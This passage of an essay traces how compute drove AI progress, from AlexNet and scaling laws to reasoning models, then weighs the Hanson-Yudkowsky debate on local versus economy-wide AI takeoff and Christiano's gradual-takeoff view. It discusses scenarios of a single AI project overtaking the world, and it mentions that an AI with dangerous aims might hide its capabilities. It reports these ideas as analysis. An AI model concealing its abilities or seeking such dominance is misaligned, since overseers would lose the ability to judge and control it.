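The turning point in vision came in 2012, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Programs trained on 1.2 million labelled examples from a collection called ImageNet, then sorted new pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, that missed the right answer 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which combined several kinds of hand-designed features, missed it 26.2% of the time, about the same as the previous year's winner. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of several networks, but even a single one missed only around 18% of the time.

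Most of AlexNet's method was old. LeCun's digit readers had already used convolutional layers, which check every part of an image for the same small pattern, and the training procedure was essentially the one in Nielsen's program. AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers compared with roughly 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used some recent improvements. They replaced the squeezing function $\sigma(z)$ with the simpler $\max(0, z)$, which made a small test network learn about six times faster. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step to keep the network from just memorising its examples.

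All this ran on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics chips, made for video games. Such chips do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is also what a neural network needs. Each had only three gigabytes of memory, so the group split the network across the two. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute by counting operations. The network needed 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each of which counts as two FLOP, and training takes three times as much compute as giving an answer:

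$$1.2 \times 10^6 \times 90 \times 0.75 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

Here 90 is the number of passes through the images. An estimate based on the speed of the chips and the five to six days of training gives almost the same answer. The total is over two million times the compute of Nielsen's digit reader. A typical AI researcher's computer in 1998, at Moravec's figure of 500 million instructions a second, would have needed about thirty years to do the same training, even if every instruction did one useful FLOP.

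So someone who had thought of AlexNet's exact design in 1998 could not have tested it. They would also have lacked ImageNet, which needed photographs from the web and tens of thousands of online workers to label them. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", which few of the founders would have said about their own programs.

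### Compute that finds the program

The founders usually thought of computing power as a means of running programs that people had written. In a trained system, most of the compute goes into finding the program, and the part that people write is short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published nanoGPT, a program that can train a language model of the kind OpenAI released in 2019. Its main files come to about 600 lines, which describe how to learn and contain nothing about grammar, history or chess. The program does rely on large software libraries, and running a training job on thousands of chips takes much more engineering.

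Training produces a list of numbers called *parameters*, which include the weights and biases in Nielsen's network. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them, or 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, one person would need nearly eight million years to write that many. OpenAI used about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3, or around 1.8 trillion for each parameter.

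A language model's parameters replace the hand-written rules. Lenat had thought people must write common sense into a program before it could learn much by reading. Language models start with random parameters and learn mainly by reading. They only have to predict the next piece of a text, but predicting well often depends on facts the text doesn't state, such as that dead people stay dead. After enough examples, the parameters come to reflect many such facts. This is a better answer to Hanson's objection than any of Sutton's cases, because common sense was the standard example of something that needed knowledge rather than speed.

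Large training runs also changed the argument between McCarthy and Moravec. McCarthy was right that the program was missing, but people found it by using large amounts of compute, which is closer to what Moravec expected. Software still matters, since a bad learning procedure can waste almost any amount of compute, but lacking the program is no longer a reason to think that compute doesn't matter.

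However, nobody can read the resulting program the way a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to benefit from direct access to its own source code. A trained network can easily read and rewrite the few hundred lines of code that trained it, but its abilities lie in billions of numbers that no one wrote and that people only partly understand. To test a change to the training code, it usually has to train another network.

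### Scaling laws

AlexNet showed that more compute had helped, but not how much further increases would help. Researchers estimated this for language models by fitting *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it.

Language models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. If a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, its error on that token is $-\ln p$. The *loss*, $L$, is the average error over many tokens. At a loss of 2, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 14%.

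Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published the first widely used results in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and found that, when neither data nor model size held a model back, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a reduction of 11%. Details such as the number of layers mattered little over a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger, so that ten times the compute would go to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text.

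This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from too little text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so total training compute is $C \approx 6ND$. The best division of a fixed compute budget is the $N$ and $D$ that minimize $L$.

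Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of school and professional subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. For several years, then, leading laboratories had been training models that were much too large for the amount of data they used.

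Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the first paper's error on the way it lowered the learning rate during training. Tomer Porian, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced both results and found other causes, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). The first paper had left out the computation used by the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models, and had used training settings that suited some model sizes better than others.

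The second paper also needed correcting. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues read its data points off a published graph and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They found that Hoffmann's published constants fitted the data poorly, and that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs.

| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
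|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

For Chinchilla's training compute, the original constants give an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters, which does not match the paper's other two methods or the model DeepMind built. The new constants give about 72 billion parameters and just under 20 tokens per parameter, so the re-fit supports the paper's main conclusion better than the original fit did.

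The corrected formula gives a clearer idea of what ten times more compute buys. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, the best model becomes about 3.3 times as large and reads about 3.1 times as much text. The part of the loss above $E$ shrinks by the factor

$$10^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = 10^{-0.178} \approx 0.66,$$

from 0.157 to 0.104. The total loss falls from 1.974 to 1.921, which is less than 3%.

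The gain per token is small for ten times the money, but it adds up over longer text. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model gives the true text about 200 times the probability that the smaller one does. The practical value of this is hard to judge, because the formula predicts loss but not which abilities will appear at a given loss. No theory guarantees that the curve will continue beyond the runs used to fit it.

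Scaling laws let companies forecast part of their own progress, which the field's founders could not do. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

### The growth of training runs

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero had used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, whereas Moore's law, with a two-year doubling time, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. An addendum covering 1959 to 2012 found that training compute had doubled about every two years before AlexNet, roughly in line with the falling price of computing.

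Better chips explained only part of the growth in computing power used for large training runs. According to OpenAI, the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

The 3.4-month doubling trend did not last. AlphaGo Zero used far more computing power than other systems of its time, so a trend line that ended there was too steep. Our World in Data, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The largest run for which it lists an estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is nearly two billion times AlexNet's total but only about 6,000 times AlphaGo Zero's, and the latter increase amounts to growth of about 2.7-fold a year since 2017.

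For leading language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold altogether. These figures are rough, and about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch's estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction when there are reliable technical details, and by a factor of 31 when they are a best guess.

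The hardware has grown to match. AlexNet trained on two chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At a third of its full speed, the site could do AlexNet's training in about a thousandth of a second, if the work could be divided that finely.

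Sutton gave Moore's law, in the broad sense of ever cheaper computation, as the ultimate reason for his lesson. Recent growth fits that explanation badly. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2,$$

which is close to the observed growth in compute. At 1.49 a year, cheaper chips alone would have brought about an elevenfold increase in six years instead of 10,000-fold. Most of the rest came from companies spending more, which they can't keep doing at this rate for as long as chips can keep getting cheaper.

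In 2018 OpenAI pointed out that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on all hardware, so absolute limits were far away. By 2026 capital spending on AI alone was approaching that amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The leading laboratories can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but after that their growth depends on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as that of the largest training runs. Longer runs can make up the difference only for a while. The length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending runs further would stop making economic sense.

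### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Until about 2024, most of a language model's training compute went into *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning and for letting the finished model work longer on each question.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took a pre-trained model, gave it problems in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it when a checking program found the answer right. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. When it answered each problem 64 times and gave the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%, a further gain that came entirely from extra compute at the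 time of use.

Turing's limit on teaching by reward and punishment still holds. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion FLOP per token, so a 10,000-token attempt at a problem takes $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, and a right-or-wrong verdict at the end provides at most one bit. Ordinary text gives the model something to learn from at every token, using far less compute. Laboratories therefore pre-train first and use rewards afterwards, when the model already gets some answers right. An automatic checker, unlike Turing's human teacher, can mark millions of attempts a day.

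For a while this change made training runs smaller. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI did not yet know how to use much more compute productively in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and that it faced competitive pressure to release a model quickly. As Epoch AI had predicted, compute rose again with GPT-6 Astra, which now has the highest estimated training compute of any model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for the result.

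Progress sped up during this period. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of ability. Since the first "reasoning" model in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Training compute for leading models grew at a fairly steady rate over the whole period, so the total amount can't explain the difference, and how developers used it mattered a great deal.

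The cost of running models also affects how companies train them. Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects billions of requests may prefer a smaller model trained on far more tokens, because each request costs less. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as the rule recommends.

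### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people still put their intelligence into AI systems, now by designing the network and its training procedure, choosing the data and writing the labels. Even the famous image networks have convolution built in because people know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would multiply the computation needed for training "by many orders of magnitude".

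In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy, Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google tested something very close to that. They cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer, a type of network designed for language that has almost none of convolution's assumptions about images. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks. Trained on 300 million pictures, it did better, and it needed less compute than the best convolutional networks. So Brooks was right that built-in knowledge helps when data are limited, but wrong about how much compute a network would need without it. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the vision researcher Samuel Albanie, who had spent months designing such structure by hand until a simpler system with much more pre-training beat his design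 in early 2021.

His broader point about human ingenuity is harder to dismiss, since somebody had to invent the transformer architecture. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how labs run many experiments to find a good training recipe before committing to a large run. It also notes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals.

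Sutton still wanted people to contribute, but by building in methods for discovering things instead of what they had already discovered. A transformer can learn from text, images or protein sequences, while Deep Blue's 8,000 patterns were useless for anything but chess. If people now put their ingenuity into one design that serves thousands of tasks, that is a real change from designing a separate system for each one. Sutton's lesson then becomes advice about which kind of human knowledge to use, which is easier to defend than the claim that computation always wins.

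Brooks also complained that only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, and that chips were no longer improving fast enough to help. The first claim was correct and is even more so now. The second was too pessimistic, at least for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023. He added that a brain uses 20 watts while the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500. That is still a good reason to think that far more efficient methods exist, and McCarthy would have agreed, but companies built the inefficient ones first.

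### Running out of text

Brooks also noted that networks may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful. Trained models have narrowed this gap, since they can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though it had first been trained on far more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

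The supply of such reading is limited. Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have written the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, after allowing for quality and for training on the same text more than once. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

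$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \times (3 \times 10^{14}) = 2.7 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is only about 29 times the estimate for Astra, or roughly two years of growth at the recent rate. Beyond that point, making the model larger reduces the second term in Hoffmann's formula but not the third, which depends on data.

AlphaGo Zero suggests one way around the limit, because it made all its own data by playing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming works similarly. It is easiest where a computer can check the answer, and a proof is much easier to check than a business plan or a history essay. Models can also write text for other models to learn from, but somebody still has to separate the good text from the bad. A shortage of human writing will therefore probably hold back some abilities much more than others.

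### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton disagreed with the many people who took the success of language models as proof of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that the models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He therefore expected them to reach the limits of that knowledge and lose out to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

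He also argued, more basically, that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal beyond the next token, he said, so it has no measure of whether its output is right. An animal, by contrast, acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life.

Patel replied that imitation and experience can work together, with human text giving the model a starting point for earning rewards. AlphaGo's history supports both views. Human games were a useful start in 2016, and a year later DeepMind did better without them. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and nobody has yet trained a generally capable system from experience alone.

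The results since then count against the stronger form of Sutton's objection. Reinforcement learning gives a model a goal and feedback on whether it has met it. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, a result it could not have copied, since the best previous bound was 240. Sutton's complaint about lifelong learning has held up better. A model in use can keep notes and look things up, but its parameters mostly stay fixed until its developers train it again.

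## A small team or a whole industry: the Hanson-Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog they shared. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that growth could then speed up enormously. They disagreed about whether this would happen across a whole economy or inside one project that improved so quickly it overtook the rest of the world. By 2026 only very large companies could afford a leading training run, which bears on their dispute.

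*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a 2011 public debate, and some later summaries. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 10%.

### Hanson's case

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe such a plan could work, and why anyone should find it more believable if an AI were doing it.

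The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead in a technology unusually well suited to improving itself, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ because its output would improve its own abilities much faster than the output of Engelbart's team had improved theirs.

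The main disagreement was about the relative importance of architecture, the general design of a mind, and content, which for Hanson included facts but also routines, strategies and a sense of which patterns deserve attention. He compared a mind to New York. The city has obvious design faults, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because New York's value lies in the millions of people and businesses already there. He likewise expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". He wrote in 2011 that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture contributed only a little.

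Hanson also looked at three great accelerations in past growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. He thought each had come mainly from better ways of spreading innovations. The gains were shared more evenly each time. Early humans displaced their rivals, who could not copy them. When farming spread, perhaps half of the change came from farmers taking over land and half from their neighbours copying or marrying them. The industrial revolution made Britain rich, but other countries soon followed.

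Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario looked extreme against this record. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from far weaker than one person to stronger than the whole world. Doing that in a week would take about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the critical point and a smaller jump after it, and that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

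In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson put his case in terms of how "lumpy" progress is. In most fields, he said, a few big advances come with a great many small ones, and the big ones make up a small share of the total. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average and depends on $n$ equal steps, each of which takes an unpredictable time and can start only when the last one is finished. The typical error in the arrival date, as a share of the average wait, is then

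$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If AI takes a single step to achieve, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year, and people would have to prepare immediately. If it takes 100 steps, a forecast of its arrival would typically be off by only 20 years, so an early surprise is very unlikely. Hanson thought AI was closer to the 100-step case and at least a century away, so in 2019 he considered it too early to put much effort into the risks.

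Hanson's estimate of a century now looks far too long. But he could still be right that progress comes in small steps, because small steps can follow each other quickly when companies spend much more money on them. OpenAI used about 3,000 times as much compute to train GPT-6 Astra as it used for GPT-3 in 2020.

### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay in one place

Yudkowsky began his argument for a local takeoff with the AI research of his time, in which nearly every project had its own design. People could share raw data, such as records of chess games, but they rarely transferred what one program had learned to another. He thought this would be hard even between two AIs with identical code. If each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, they would in effect think in different languages. He also expected cheaper computing to make sharing less attractive, because each AI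 could learn from the data again.

Yudkowsky also expected improvements in design to stay with the AI that made them, because he thought an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI built differently. Any further gains that built on those improvements would stay with it too.

Yudkowsky also thought few insights were missing. In the 2011 debate he guessed about ten, "definitely not one" and not a thousand. If the number is that small, one team might find the last of them. He also thought that a mind able to do biology research as well as a person would need abilities that worked for many other jobs. He therefore didn't expect an economy of specialised AIs that matched people only collectively, any more than he expected a country whose factories could make only toasters.

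Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge on one. Early cars ran on steam as well as petrol, and many early ideas for office machines are now forgotten. Once people learn what works, they adopt common standards and can use each other's improvements. He thought AI looked varied because it was young, and because researchers got more credit for new designs than for building on old ones.

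Yudkowsky pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking as evidence that an AI could go well beyond it. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a fair objection to the claim that improvement would be quick, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point that human thinking leaves room for improvement.

Yudkowsky thought that even shared growth wouldn't necessarily be good for people. AIs might trade improvements with one another, but nobody could install those improvements in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country that can't adopt any of the new technology around it.

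The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the 2011 debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said this proved little. Both sides had lost votes, and the number of undecided people had grown.

### Scoring the predictions

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked whose predictions in the book had held up. 1a3orn used only this collection, to avoid picking out each man's best or worst remarks, and considered only predictions on which there was already good evidence. For each, 1a3orn asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge.

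| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-written store of common sense | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first | AI | Brain emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Sharing what AIs have learned | Very difficult | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Sharing improvements in design | They mostly stay in one project | They spread | Hanson |
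| Main source of progress | Algorithms | Content and compute | Hanson |

The verdict on Cyc is the least controversial. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the leading ones didn't need to. Emulation counts for less because both men were very unsure about it.

The comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dispute the post's verdict on sharing content. 1a3orn's evidence was that developers adapt trained language models to handle images, and that averaging the weights of two related networks can combine their abilities. Commenters answered that averaging generally works only when the networks share the early part of their training, and that nobody can simply copy a learned fact from one model to another. Companies mostly train new models from scratch, and one commenter thought Hanson's view should have led people to expect much more reuse.

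Both sides have a point, because sharing between models now happens mainly through text. In *distillation*, one model writes answers and another trains on them. Yudkowsky was largely right that the internal representations of separately trained models are incompatible, but he underestimated how much the models could pass on in ordinary language.

The dispute over design is easier to judge. Most leading systems now use some form of transformer, and an improvement to transformers can help with language, images and speech. Hanson predicted this convergence when the field showed little sign of it. But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that rewrites itself, and such an AI might not share the improvements it finds. The sharing so far has been between human researchers, who publish papers and change jobs.

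1a3orn considered Yudkowsky "quite wrong" about compute, perhaps the central trend of the period. AlexNet ran mostly old methods on much better hardware, as Hanson's account would suggest. One commenter replied that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the transformer if they had been given modern chips, but might have gotten a long way on their own computers if they had been given the paper that describes it.

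Some arithmetic shows how far. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, could do about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Training GPT-3 at that speed would have taken

$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{10^{15}} = 3.1 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly ten years, even if the machine had never fallen below its top speed. GPT-J, a much smaller language model from 2021, would have taken between five and six months. So the right paper would have been very valuable in 2008, but mainly to whoever controlled the world's largest computer. That is some way from the desktop machine on which Yudkowsky thought a human-level mind might run.

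Other commenters noted that people can run a trained language model on a laptop, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than the cost of training does. 1a3orn answered that models small enough to run on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning.

Three further questions were harder to judge. Yudkowsky had argued that a good architecture could do without much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and he cited AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded without learning from human games, as support. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge. 1a3orn added that later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. This is true of StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, with some help from rewards and rules that people designed. Language models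 matter more here because they are the most general systems and learn from an enormous amount of human writing. One commenter would have given this point to Hanson.

It was also unclear whether progress had come from a few insights or many. 1a3orn leaned towards many, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter thought the main difference was more compute and the engineering needed to use it, and expected someone to match GPT-4 soon with a very simple program.

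The remaining question was whether simple architectures would work across many subjects. Yudkowsky has said that events proved him right about this, but 1a3orn searched the book and found no clear prediction of it.

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, but that depends on how one counts. Hanson's points for sharing content and for sharing improvements both come from his expectation that designs would converge. If that expectation counts only once, the easy predictions split two to two. 1a3orn also warned that the sample was small and admitted to skimming parts of the book. The score provides little evidence on the original question, since nobody has yet seen whether an AI that can do all its own research would leave everyone else behind.

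### What Yudkowsky concluded

Yudkowsky thinks the evidence favours him by a wide margin. He has written that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He had expected a general mind to need a fairly complicated architecture, and he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity was enough and how quickly such systems improved with more compute.

This counts against Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general. Lenat's staff would have needed separate rules for cooking, law and chemistry, but one training procedure can cover all three. Hanson was right that a mind needs a vast amount of content, but he mistakenly thought that typing it in was a promising way to supply it.

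But the same surprise counts against Yudkowsky's own account of takeoff. He now thinks more compute alone could take a system to human level or somewhat beyond, without recursive self-improvement or the other mechanisms he relied on in 2008. Abilities might therefore rise quickly before any self-improving takeoff began. He also finds it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence, though he isn't sure this would help.

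In 2008 he had described almost exactly this possibility. Programmers with only partial insight would build a mind that was good at many tasks but couldn't redesign itself, and that might already be using huge amounts of hardware. They would improve its abilities fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as the human average. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. The scenario matches how language models developed well, at least until they began to contribute much to AI research.

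He also expected that such a mind would not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very clever person without ever understanding its own workings well enough to take off. This prediction is a much better test of his theory than anything in the 2023 scoring, and it has only recently become possible to check it.

### The industry of 2026

The basement project looks less plausible than it did in 2008. GPT-6 Astra took about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100 working at a third of its top speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would need

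$$\frac{9.4 \times 10^{26}}{\frac{1}{3} \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 780 \text{ million hours}$$

to do this. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the bill comes to roughly $1.6 billion, before salaries, failed runs and experiments. Newer chips would do it for less, but not for the budget of a small charity like the Singularity Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public models, and only a handful of other companies could pay for a run this large.

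Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has said that the argument has mostly shifted as a result, from whether nine researchers could take over the world to whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion as it develops AI.

Methods still spread quickly between these companies and beyond them. As Hanson would expect, companies that follow can spend much less than those that lead. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model with similar scores on many tests, along with its weights and a description of the method. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying language model at $5.6 million in rented computing, not counting the research leading up to it.

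Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model such as DeepSeek's, because its developer has published the parameters. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. The true gap is larger than the gap between public models, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

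Whether a few months is a small lead depends on the speed of progress. If abilities double every $d$ months, on whatever scale measures them, a lead of $L$ months puts the front-runner ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

If abilities double every year, a three-month lead puts the leader 19% ahead. If they double every week, the same lead puts it ahead by a factor of about 8,000. Rapid copying therefore supports Hanson's picture only as long as progress is slower than the copying. A participant in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), an online discussion of the debate, similarly argued that the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests would be a very long time if human-level AI were driving the research. The same participant thought Hanson's argument worked better against a basement team than against a state that starts with a large share of the world's researchers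 and can keep secrets. A very large company may now be closer to such a state than to a basement team.

### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Hanson's full scenario has become less relevant because he thought emulated brains would probably come first, and Christiano is now the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Christiano's argument with Yudkowsky. Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

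World output has recently doubled about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one would take 100%. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be by far the fastest growth in history, and might leave only a few years between the first unmistakable signs and a completely transformed economy. He gives the faster alternative a probability of about a third.

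His main reason is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier, and that the worse version is already useful. He applies this to recursive self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be AIs that are mediocre at it. They will speed up research somewhat, so the economy will already be growing faster when the better ones arrive. This argument works even if AI comes from one simple design that improves with scale, rather than from Hanson's many separate tools.

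Yudkowsky replied that useful precursors may not show up in economic statistics. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, and an AI with dangerous aims might hide its capabilities. He also gave examples of inventions whose earlier versions were nearly worthless. Nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb shortly before the first one, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by putting larger wings on an earlier failed aircraft.

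The two also disagreed about what the jump from chimpanzees to humans implies for AI. Christiano thinks it's weak evidence, because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. But companies are looking for changes that make AI more useful, so they should find the easy ones early. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the shape of the curve of AI progress, but didn't think it showed that progress would be gradual. Christiano's answer is good, but it assumes that companies know where to look, and the oversized language models they trained before Chinchilla suggest that they don't always.

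In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, his collection of brief posts on LessWrong, Christiano argued that the gradual view implies what has happened so far, while the fast view merely allows it. He compared this to two people who disagree about when the world will end. Alice says it will end at time 1, and Bob says it could equally well end at any moment between 0 and 1. If someone first thinks both equally likely to be right, and the world is still there at time $t$, the probability that Bob is right has fallen to

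$$\frac{1-t}{2-t}.$$

Halfway through, it is one third, and at $t = 0.9$ it is about 9%. The argument is sound if people who held the fast view thought a sudden jump had a real chance of happening by now. It is much weaker against someone who expected the jump only after AI could do most AI research, because that person also expected years without a jump before then.

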